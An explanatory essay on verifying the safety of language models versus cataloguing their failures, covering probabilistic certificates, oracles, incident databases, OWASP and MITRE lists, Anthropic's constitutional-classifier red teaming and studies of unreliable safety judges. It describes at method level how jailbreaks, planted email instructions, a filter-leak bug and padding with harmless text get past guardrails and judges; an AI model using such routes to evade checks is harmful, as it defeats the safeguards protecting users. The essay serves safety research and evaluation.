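# Verifying the safety of large language models, or listing their failures

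## What it means to verify a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on huge collections of writing, adjust it to follow instructions and decline some requests, and build it into chatbots, coding tools and office software. Most safety research looks for ways these models fail, such as inventing facts, repeating private data from their training text, writing insecure code, or giving a harmful answer once somebody has found the right wording. Much less research tries to establish that a stated failure cannot happen, or happens no more often than a stated rate. Researchers disagree about how to divide their effort between the two, partly because they disagree about what anyone could establish about such a program.

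*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 370 references and found that research focused on identifying vulnerabilities, "with limited efforts on systematic approaches to evaluate and verify" safety. It reported a "conspicuous absence" of work on verification in the strict sense. That was a fair description of 2023 but is now out of date. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), for example, computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt breaks a stated rule.

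The survey also proposed a division of labour, in four families of technique:

- Falsification and evaluation: people and programs hunt for failures and estimate how common they are. Red teams, who attack a system in order to find its weak points, belong here, and so do benchmarks.
- Verification: a mathematical argument covers cases that nobody has run.
- Runtime monitoring: a separate check on the model's inputs and outputs while people are using it.
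- Regulation and ethical use: rules for whatever the technical means leave over.

Huang and colleagues would start with falsification, alongside techniques for explaining a model's output, which help find the cause of a failure. Verification usually takes a lot of resources, so they would use it only on a model that has passed the less demanding stages. If the model fails those stages, the developers go back to training.

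Testing a model before verifying it makes economic sense, because a proof about a model isn't worth paying for if a tester can quickly find a failure. But if testers can always find some failure, verification will never begin. The order works better when applied to one property at a time. For example, a model that writes insecure code may still be worth verifying for whether it leaks addresses.

### How a language model answers

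"Passing" is hard to define for a language model, because the model can give different answers to the same question. It works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the response reaches a maximum length.

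The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. For a response made of tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n$ to a prompt $p$, Wadhwa and colleagues write

$$\mu_p(t_1 \cdots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

where each factor is the model's probability for one token, given the prompt and everything written so far.

Suppose an email assistant drafts replies for a company's staff and must not reveal private addresses. A stranger asks for Dana's address. The model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "dana" as the first token of the reply, then 0.5 to the at-sign, then 0.8 to the right domain. The product is 0.008, so eight replies in a thousand begin with Dana's address. Some of them end there and others continue, and each complete reply has its own smaller probability, but all of them leak the address. The probability of a leak is the sum of the probabilities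 of all responses that contain the address, including those that begin with an apology and reveal it later.

Verifying a language model therefore means verifying a probability distribution over whole responses. Huang and colleagues describe this as a noticeable difference from the networks for which most verification techniques were designed, such as image classifiers, which give the same output each time for the same input. The distribution also depends on settings outside the model. The figures above assume that the software samples from the model's raw probabilities (a "temperature" of 1). If a developer sets the software to favour likely tokens more strongly, the same model produces a different distribution.

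### System, environment, property

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that specifies systems mathematically and proves things about them. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) sets out the field's standard question, which is whether a system S satisfies a property Φ in an environment E. A verifier takes Φ and models of S and E, and returns yes or no. With a no, it typically supplies a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. With a yes, some tools supply a certificate, the reasoning or data that other people can use to check the answer.

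All three inputs need some care even for the email assistant.

The system S might be the language model alone, or the model together with its sampling settings, the company's standing instructions and a filter on outgoing mail. A verdict about one may not hold for another, or for the same system after an update. Huang and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's models, which found that their behaviour had changed significantly.

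The environment E is everything that can reach the assistant, including a stranger's email with instructions planted in it. The traditional way to model an unknown environment is to over-approximate it by allowing more than can really happen. Seshia and colleagues, whose example is a car in rush-hour traffic, warn that for AI systems this is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that the exercise becomes useless. Allowing any text at all over-approximates what ordinary customers send the assistant, but it is close to accurate if one of the senders is an attacker who can write anything.

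The property Φ is a statement about the system's behaviour that is either true or false, such as "the assistant never sends an address on the private list". Seshia and colleagues give the still useful advice to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than of the component that learned from data. For example, it is fairly easy to state that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object, but hard to define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian. Discretion is similarly hard to define, but we can easily specify what must not appear in outgoing mail.

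### The oracle, and what it leaves out

A specification is a property written precisely enough for a procedure to check. For example, "no reply contains a string on this list" is a specification, but "respect people's privacy" is too imprecise to be one. The procedure that decides whether a response satisfies the specification is called the oracle, a term from software testing. Wadhwa and colleagues use a privacy oracle that reports a violation when a response contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of emails from the collapsed energy company. Other oracles are code analysers, trained classifiers, or a second language model acting as judge. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that a person is the final oracle when no automatic method is adequate.

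*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the two kinds of mistakes oracles make. In a miss, the oracle passes a wrong output, such as when the assistant writes "dana, then the at-sign, then the company's usual domain" and a plain string match doesn't detect the address. In a false alarm, the oracle rejects a correct output, such as when Dana asks for her own address and the filter blocks the reply.

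Both mistakes belong to validation, which means checking whether the system and its specification serve their intended purpose. Verification is narrower. It means establishing that the system meets its specification, either in every case the claim covers or up to a stated probability. An assistant can pass verification and still give out Dana's address in words. Falsification is the search for a case in which the property fails.

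A verification method is sound if its positive verdicts are never wrong, given its assumptions. A method that never gives a positive verdict is therefore sound, but useless. Barr and colleagues define soundness for oracles by comparison with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. A sound oracle accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and a complete one accepts all of it. In general, they add, no oracle is both. Because soundness is relative to assumptions, a sound method with the string match as its oracle proves something about strings on a list, and only the choice of list and oracle connects that result to anybody's privacy.

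### Why passed tests do not add up to "never"

One leaked address refutes the claim that the assistant never leaks, but harmless replies prove it only if they cover every case. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic statement of this point in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a computer at his university whose documentation described circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody could predict which ones would come up.

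The remark is too strong as a universal rule. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists the exceptions: if a function has few enough possible inputs, testing all of them is a proof, and passing a test at least proves that the function works for the case tested.

Neither exception helps much with a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{80}$ possible sequences of just sixteen tokens, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. The other exception fails because the model samples its replies, so one harmless reply to the stranger's question doesn't guarantee that the next will be harmless. Dijkstra's multiplier didn't have this problem, since a product it got right once would be right every time. If the assistant leaks in eight replies out of a thousand, a tester who asks the same question a hundred times still has a 45% chance of seeing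 no leak ($0.992^{100} \approx 0.45$).

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box, which one can only feed inputs and observe. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he also argued that programmers should write their programs using structures for which a proof is practical. Huang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for language models. They argue that methods that work through a network's internal parameters will not scale to billions of them, so research should concentrate on black-box techniques. The Stanford AI Lab describes the same tradeoff for autonomous systems in general, where treating the system as a black box improves scalability but gives up formal guarantees.

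Both arguments seem right, which is a large part of why the problem is hard. Dijkstra's programmers could choose a program's structure with the proof in mind, but training does not set a network's parameters that way. Wadhwa and colleagues offer some middle ground. They leave the parameters alone but use the next-token probabilities instead of sampling replies and counting them, so the calculation can include a response that never appears in a sample. The method requires access to those probabilities, which a developer or anyone with a downloaded model has, but an outside customer using a typical programming interface does not.

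### Never, rarely, and not so far

People say "the assistant does not leak addresses" and may mean any of three quite different things.

- Never: no reply, to any prompt that the claim covers, contains a listed address.
- At most with probability p: over a stated source of chance, a leak occurs no more often than p.
- No failure found: certain people looked in certain ways for a certain time, and came back with nothing.

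A strict "never" is usually false for the bare model, and no test is needed to show this. Standard models turn their raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which in exact arithmetic gives every token a probability above zero. So unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, the model has some chance, however tiny, of producing any listed address that fits in a reply. "Never" can still be true of a larger system, such as one with a filter that blocks every reply containing a listed string.

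"At most with probability p" survives a single leak, which a "never" does not, but it means little until someone says what is random. A result from Wadhwa and colleagues shows how much there is to say. They gave models five names with their email addresses, followed by a sixth name without one, and wrapped the request in hostile instructions of many kinds. For each of five models they concluded, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of these contexts were ones in which the model would output a listed address with probability above 10%. The 10% concerns the random draw of a reply to one fixed prompt. The 42% is a share of prompts, in a population that the researchers themselves put together. And the 95% allows for bad luck in the 300 prompts they happened to draw from it. Change the hostile instructions and the 42% may change as well. (The certificate is also bad news for the models, so verification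 does not always end in reassurance.)

"No failure found" is the weakest of the three, and it is easy to present as a stronger claim. Huang and colleagues describe a scheme in which verification reduces to checking whether the share of test cases that pass the oracle exceeds a threshold. That share applies to the assistant in use only if the cases are a random sample of the prompts it will receive, or if somebody has shown that they cover what matters. Huang and colleagues note that linking measures of test coverage to probabilistic guarantees was still an open problem.

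Some researchers would improve the search for failures. There is room to do so, since *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed research on language models and security and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. Others would rather prove properties, either of a model's own outputs, as Wadhwa and colleagues do, or of the effects those outputs have in the world, an approach called guaranteed safe AI. Huang and colleagues would combine search and proof, as would Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, whose textbook *Algorithms for Validation* covers the formulation of validation problems, falsification, the estimation of failure probabilities, formal methods and runtime monitoring.

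## What lists of found failures show

People look for failures in language models in several ways, and the choice affects how much it means when they find nothing.

The most expensive way to find failures is to pay attackers. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, invited 405 people to attack a filter designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates from usage logs that the participants put in about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). They were looking for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse, and a universal one works on the great majority of questions in a field. The participants' pay depended on how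 many of ten forbidden questions they got the model to answer.

Programs can also search for failures. Sharma and colleagues described known jailbreaks to a language model that lacked the usual training to refuse, and asked it for new ones. This costs much less than a bounty, but a model that starts from known attacks will presumably produce fairly similar ones.

A fixed benchmark takes even less work. Somebody collects a set of attack prompts once, and every developer runs it. This makes scores comparable, but the prompts don't change in response to the model under test. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's earlier answers and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, it succeeded 0–1% of the time, so a benchmark limited to that turn would make the defenders look almost perfect.

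### Who decides what goes on a public list

Some failures are discovered because they hurt somebody, and the AI Incident Database is a public archive of such cases. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how cases are added. Users submit a source, such as a news story, as a report. An editor then checks whether it describes a specific event, whether somebody was harmed or nearly harmed, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the event is already in the database, the editor attaches the report to the existing entry. Otherwise the editor writes a new entry with a title, a date, a neutral description of about 500 characters, and the names of the system, its developer, its deployer and anyone it harmed.

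If the email assistant gives Dana's address to a stranger who then harasses her, that would be an incident. If a tester gets the assistant to reveal the same address in a laboratory, it would probably count as an "issue", the guide's term for a hazard without a harmful event. Under the guide, editors count a near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule is sensible for an archive of harms, but it leaves out most of the occasions on which a safeguard worked.

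Atherton and McGregor say that the editors record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. Coverage is also patchy. Databases of this kind depend mainly on reports from citizens, data entry by volunteers and irregular donations, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of entries, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without incident.

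MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a different sort of catalogue called ATLAS. Its entries are techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with countermeasures and case studies. Outsiders can propose additions, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank sixteen companies for contributions, among them Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Each technique carries a label for the evidence behind it, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as follows:

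- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels are useful to someone deciding what to defend against first. They don't say how often a technique works, or against which models.

The size of the catalogue is also hard to interpret. In September 2025 ATLAS held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, 112 in all. By the May 2026 release it held about 170, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. This increase of about 50% doesn't measure how much more vulnerable AI systems had become, because MITRE had also made it easier to submit a technique and had moved to monthly releases.

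The best-known list is probably the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP (2026) credits the August 2026 edition to hundreds of security experts, who supply explanations, attack scenarios and countermeasures. The list, in the order that SC Media reports, is:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
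5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, such as instructions planted in a stranger's email. It came first on OWASP's list because practitioners ranked it first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent them.

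That may well be right, but we would also see a low count if attackers rarely attempted prompt injection, or if victims rarely noticed or reported it. We can't tell from the count which explanation is correct. The practitioners' ranking is a judgement about where the danger lies, made partly by people whose job is to defend against it.

### Rando's case against more jailbreak papers

Academic researchers add to these lists mostly by publishing jailbreaks. One of them, Javier Rando, asked the others to stop in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 essay for the blog track of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. He complains that jailbreaks have become a new ImageNet, referring to the collection of labelled photographs on which research groups competed for years to get slightly higher scores.

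Rando's argument depends on the distinction between finding a new vulnerability and improving an attack on a known one. A new vulnerability helps people understand how a model's security fails. A better attack on a known vulnerability typically raises the success rate by about 5% on models already known to be breakable, which Rando finds "not very interesting academically". As evidence, he points out that researchers who want to measure robustness still use GCG, an early automated attack, and ignore the slightly improved versions that followed.

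Rando thinks major conferences should accept a jailbreak paper if it exposes a weakness in a model or defence that somebody claims is robust, using requests that the system's own policy forbids. He also wants researchers to explore new threat models, meaning new assumptions about what an attacker can see and change, as products come to accept images or act on a user's behalf. He would reject a paper that only adds another fictional scenario for a role-playing jailbreak. He sees equally little value in showing that a small change to a patched attack gets past the patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

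He also records colleagues' replies. Some argued that even incremental work has value, because it draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather those people worked on problems where they would make more difference. Others doubted that researchers can judge the value of their own work, since everyone tends to think their own paper is the exception. He concedes this too, and suggests talking to reviewers and colleagues before starting.

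The most substantive reply was that deployed systems are getting more robust. Rando agrees, but he thinks most of the improvement comes from wrapping models in complex closed systems with many components, which protects users today but makes it harder for outsiders to find out how the systems work. He says worst-case robustness remains unsolved and people have found some way to break every system.

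It is probably often hard to tell a new vulnerability from a better attack, because no one can be sure that two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness until someone understands that weakness. A developer about to release a model may also care about a 5% improvement that doesn't interest an academic. Still, if Rando is even roughly right, the length of a list of jailbreaks is a poor measure of knowledge, because a hundred role-playing scenarios could all exploit the same weakness.

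### What a catalogue is good for

The best argument for cataloguing failures is that a counterexample can refute a claim of robustness, and many such claims have been made. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adapting general search methods to each one. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Rando should approve of this work, even if the search methods weren't new, because the defenders had claimed robustness. The results are a good reason to distrust a new defence's near-zero figure until someone has seriously tried to break it, though they don't prove that it will break.

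Failures also show which properties a specification needs to include, which matters because verification can't check a property that nobody has written down. A company writing a specification for its email assistant from scratch would probably think of leaked addresses, but it might not think of unbounded consumption, where an outsider runs up the company's bill or takes the service down by making the model do too much work.

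A safety proof can miss a failure because it relies on an inaccurate description of the system. During Anthropic's bounty programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which went on sending up to 128 tokens of a response after the filter had flagged it. This could have happened even if the filter had been proven to flag every harmful response. The participant found the mistake by attacking the whole system, whereas a verifier would have worked from a description in which flagged text never reaches the user.

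Finally, known failures can serve as training data for a defence.

### Constitutional classifiers

The filter in that bounty programme is an example. Anthropic calls the design constitutional classifiers. It is a guardrail, a separate filter that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to forbid and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model then wrote example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks to them, then added the output of their automated search and a large pool of harmless text. They trained two classifiers on this data, one that reads the prompt and another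 that reads the response as the model produces it, so that it can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test of one version of their classifiers, using jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The model refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

With the guardrail, refusals on real Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, which seems likely, the guardrail wrongly refused almost four extra requests in every thousand. Anthropic describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant, so chance could account for it.

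The bounty programme's results don't simply add to this evidence, because participants attacked an earlier prototype that refused substantially more requests than later versions did. No participant got answers to all ten questions at even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though some did extract harmful information. The system that people attacked for thousands of hours was therefore not the one for which Sharma and colleagues found only a modest increase in refusals.

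Further attacks then exposed weaknesses in the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk vulnerabilities from 695,000 red-team queries. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if one attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and four of the attacks worked on all eight. The attacks succeeded partly because one classifier received only the prompt and the other only the response, and some exchanges look harmful only when both are read together.

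The researchers therefore tried a classifier that reads the response together with the prompt, and red teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. That is about half the earlier rate per query. The numbers are small, though. At the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer roughly one time in five, so luck could explain the improvement. (The calculation treats the finds as independent, which is generous for attackers who learn as they go.)

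The final version adds a first check that needs little computation. This check monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system silently alongside real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Anthropic says it adds about 1% more computation. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

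That last result does not rule out a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, participants in the bounty programme also found none for an intermediate version, but expert attackers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What would make the search systematic

A red team that finds nothing after 1,700 hours would like to know how much of the ground it has covered. Huang and colleagues treat this as one of three things that an automated search needs:

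- An oracle, such as the language models that graded answers in Anthropic's red teaming. They used a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half of what an unguarded model scored.
- A test generator, which produces the prompts. A person can do this job, but Huang and colleagues want to automate it because human expertise is expensive and scarce.
- A coverage metric, which gives the tests run so far as a percentage of the cases that somebody ought to test.

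Red teams have the first two. The third is difficult because someone has to say which cases should be tested, and there is no obvious way to do that for text.

Programmers often measure coverage by the share of a program's lines that their tests run. This is nearly useless for a language model, since practically every prompt runs the same code and a single test would score close to 100%. Researchers have devised other metrics for smaller neural networks that are based on what happens inside the network. For language models, Huang and colleagues, who prefer black-box methods, would explore the space of inputs instead.

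That space has no natural order. Dijkstra's multiplier took pairs of integers, so a tester could at least try the largest, the smallest and a spread in between. In emails, "Do send Dana's address" and "Don't send Dana's address" differ by three characters but have opposite meanings, while two polite requests for the address may have hardly a word in common. Huang and colleagues point out that test generators depend on being able to order inputs. Responses are also random, so it isn't clear how many times a prompt must pass before it counts as covered.

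One workaround is to divide prompts into categories. A team might pair each of OWASP's ten risks with each of twenty languages, write one prompt for each of the 200 combinations, and report 100% coverage. If the team then learned that its customers also use a twenty-first language, coverage would drop to about 95%, even though neither the model nor the tests had changed.

Even a full grid leaves most of each cell untested. Suppose that one in a thousand of the French prompts about private information makes the assistant leak some. A team that picks a hundred of those prompts at random has a 90% chance of seeing no leak ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$), and the grid's designers asked for only one prompt per cell.

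A full grid supports conclusions about untested prompts only if the model has been shown to behave the same way throughout each cell. Jailbreaks are strong evidence that it doesn't, because a model can refuse a forbidden question in one wording and answer it in another, even in the same language. A high coverage score therefore carries no known guarantee about untested prompts.

If a team draws its prompts independently from a stated distribution, it can use standard results such as Chebyshev's inequality to bound the failure rate from its tests, even if the model behaves differently on similar prompts. A team that picks prompts to fill cells loses the randomness those results require. It could recover some of it by sampling randomly within each cell, if it also knew what share of its users' prompts falls into each one.

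## Stating a safety property so that it can be checked

Anyone who counts the leaks in a thousand replies needs a specification of what a leak is. So does a program that computes the probability of a leak, and so does a filter that blocks leaks. Seshia and colleagues note that good specifications are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has succeeded. A chatbot's task is close to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and they think it may be impossible to write a specification for an AI component with a task like that.

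How hard it is depends on the property. It helps to sort properties into five kinds:

- Form: the reply is valid computer code, or contains no string on a list. A short program can decide this, and everyone who runs it gets the same answer.
- Score: a trained classifier rates the reply's toxicity below 0.5. This is just as exact, but the classifier learned from examples, so nobody can say precisely what the number measures.
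- Meaning: the reply is true, or harmless. The oracle has to understand the reply and often needs to know facts that aren't in it.
- Aims: the model is honest. A lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence, so the reply alone doesn't settle the matter.
- Consequences: nobody gets hurt because of the reply. This depends on what people do with it, so a proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that predicts what the system's outputs would cause.

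Researchers often replace a property with one that is easier to check. No procedure can decide in general whether a piece of code is secure, so Wadhwa and colleagues check code against rules that describe known insecure patterns. This replaces a property of what the code does with a property of how it is written. The substitution is reasonable as long as nobody reports the result as "the code is secure".

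### Four versions of one rule

Suppose the company with the email assistant wants a specification for "reveals no private email address". It could write at least four.

| Specification | What it misses | What it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| List match: no reply contains a string on the private list | A new employee's address that nobody has added yet; any address spelled out in words | Sending Dana her own address |
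| Pattern match: no reply contains text in the form of an email address | Addresses spelled out in words, or split across two replies | The public support address; an invented example |
| Judge's verdict: a language model reads the reply and finds no private address in it | A private address that looks like a public one; replies written to mislead the judge | A refusal that goes on to discuss why addresses are private |
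| Norm: each address goes only to people entitled to have it | An impostor who has got past the login | A disclosure that the rules didn't foresee, such as in an emergency |

The pattern match catches the new employee's address, but it would make the assistant nearly useless, because ordinary business emails are full of addresses. A judge can recognise an address spelled out in words, but it can't determine which addresses are private unless somebody gives it that information.

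Of the four versions, the norm is the closest to what people mean by privacy and the only one whose verdict depends on who is asking. The same reply can be fine when it goes to Dana and a violation when it goes to a stranger, so the oracle needs the recipient's identity and a table of who may have which address, as well as the reply. The identity should come from the company's login system, since a stranger can write "I am Dana" in an email. The norm then becomes a property of form again, because the oracle only has to check that the table allows this recipient to have every address in the reply. The hard part is writing a table that matches what people would consent to.

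### How often judges get safety verdicts wrong

To check properties that depend on a reply's meaning, researchers mostly use judges, because people can't read enough replies. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four judges that anyone can download. They counted each judge's mistakes on 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful. Then they had a language model rewrite the answers as stories, which didn't change the human labels. In a separate test, they put harmless text before and after each original answer to mislead the judge.

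| Judge | False alarms, original answers | Misses, original answers | Misses, rewritten as stories | Misses, harmless text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Each percentage comes from 50 answers, so a 2% miss rate is one missed answer and small differences mean little, but the large differences are alarming. WildGuard had the lowest miss rate on the original answers, yet it missed every harmful answer surrounded by harmless text. HarmBench withstood that test, but its miss rate rose to 94% when the researchers added a very long harmless passage at the end. The researchers inserted all this text themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an attacker could get a model to write it.

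*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers from actual attacks. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models, using 100 harmful requests. People labelled 6,642 of the answers that one judge had rated as harmful, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges. On average, those four judges were right between 50% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

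That figure is probably too pessimistic about judges in general. People labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample mostly lacks the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, and every harmless answer in it is one that judge had got wrong. The sample also leaves out the harmful answers that judge missed, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about misses. Labellers used a loose definition of "harmful" that covered any answer in which the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed in practice.

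False alarms can seriously distort research on attacks. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 tries will produce about ten false alarms. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

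A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem. For several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong.

Errors also vary with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. They can lean heavily to one side too. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts without seeing them and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly. (Three misses in 500 verdicts is not a miss rate of 0.6%, because the miss rate depends on how many of the 500 answers were harmful.)

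The judges in the two larger studies date from 2024. A current frontier model would probably do better on ordinary answers, but it would need its own test on answers written to mislead it.

### From a measured rate to a true one

A judge with a known error rate can still be useful. Let $r$ be the true rate of violations, $c$ the share of violations that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

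$$m = f + (c - f)\,r,$$

where $m$ is the rate that the judge reports, leaving aside the luck of the sample. Suppose the judge catches 80% of violations and reports a rate of at most 0.1%. If it never raises a false alarm, the true rate is at most $0.1\% / 0.8 = 0.125\%$. If it does raise some, part of the reported 0.1% isn't real and the true rate is lower still. So the company can claim 0.125% without knowing the false-alarm rate.

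It requires the 80% catch rate to hold for the replies in question. If an attacker's replies reduce the catch rate to 10%, as the added text did for ShieldGemma, the same reported rate of 0.1% is compatible with a true rate of 1%. If the catch rate falls to zero, as WildGuard's did, the reported rate puts no limit on the true rate.

The catch rate can also change without an attack. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions, and scored the judges on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In biology, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In mathematics, its scores were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. The study tested exam answers rather than safety, but I expect the same problem with safety verdicts, so a company that measured its judge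 on last year's assistant shouldn't assume the figure holds for this year's.

A judge that wrongly flags 12% of harmless replies will report a violation rate of about 12% for an assistant that never commits a violation. Feng and colleagues correct for this by estimating $c$ and $f$ from a small sample labeled by people. They then require the judge's reported rate to fall below a threshold adjusted for both, with a margin for errors in the estimates. In one illustration, they use 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels to certify a failure rate below 25%.

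The correction is much less practical for rare failures. To certify a rate of 0.1%, the company would have to know the judge's 12% false-alarm rate to within about 0.05 percentage points, which takes about 1.6 million labelled harmless replies. Having people read the replies that the judge flags, about 1,200 in every 10,000, would take far less work. That would remove the false alarms and leave only the judge's misses to account for.

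### Lumos, a language for specifications

An oracle is only part of a specification. Somebody also has to state which prompts the claim covers and how likely each one is, and researchers usually leave this buried in the code of their experiments. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, propose a small programming language for writing it down. Its building blocks are:

- a graph, which is a set of items with links between related ones (the items might be questions, medicines or obstacles on a road);
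- a command that picks items at random, with whatever weights the programmer chooses;
- templates that turn the chosen items into a prompt, and calls to outside tools, such as a simulator that draws a street scene;
- a call to the model under test, and a call to an oracle, which can be a string match, a classifier or a judge;
- a pair of commands, `estimateProb` and `toEstimate`, that mark the start and end of one trial. Lumos repeats the trial as often as the programmer asks and computes a range for the probability that the property holds.

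One of their specifications concerns conversations about buying illegal drugs. The graph contains seven questions and links those with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random and puts it to the model. It then picks a second question linked to the first, and a third linked to the second, without repeating any, and asks each one with the whole conversation so far included. The trial succeeds if the judge rates all three answers safe. The resulting range applies only to conversations drawn in this way.

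A short program like this is easier to inspect and change than a long script. With a few more lines, for example, the next question can depend on whether the model refused the last one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs for all the specifications the researchers gave it in English, though they revised some descriptions up to three times.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to certify two small models that answer questions about images, with 200 simulated driving scenes per specification. In one specification, the road was always clear and the question was whether a right turn was possible, so the correct answer was always yes. With 95% confidence, Qwen2-VL had a 78–88% probability of answering correctly in clear weather and a 3–10% probability in heavy rain. The researchers call this a critical safety failure, but in the example they print, the model advises against the turn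 because visibility is poor, which is over-cautious but not obviously dangerous. The certificate establishes that the model rarely says yes in the rain, but deciding whether that is unsafe is a matter of validation. The other model, Llava, made a more worrying error in one scene, where it answered that the road was clear when there was a barrier ahead.

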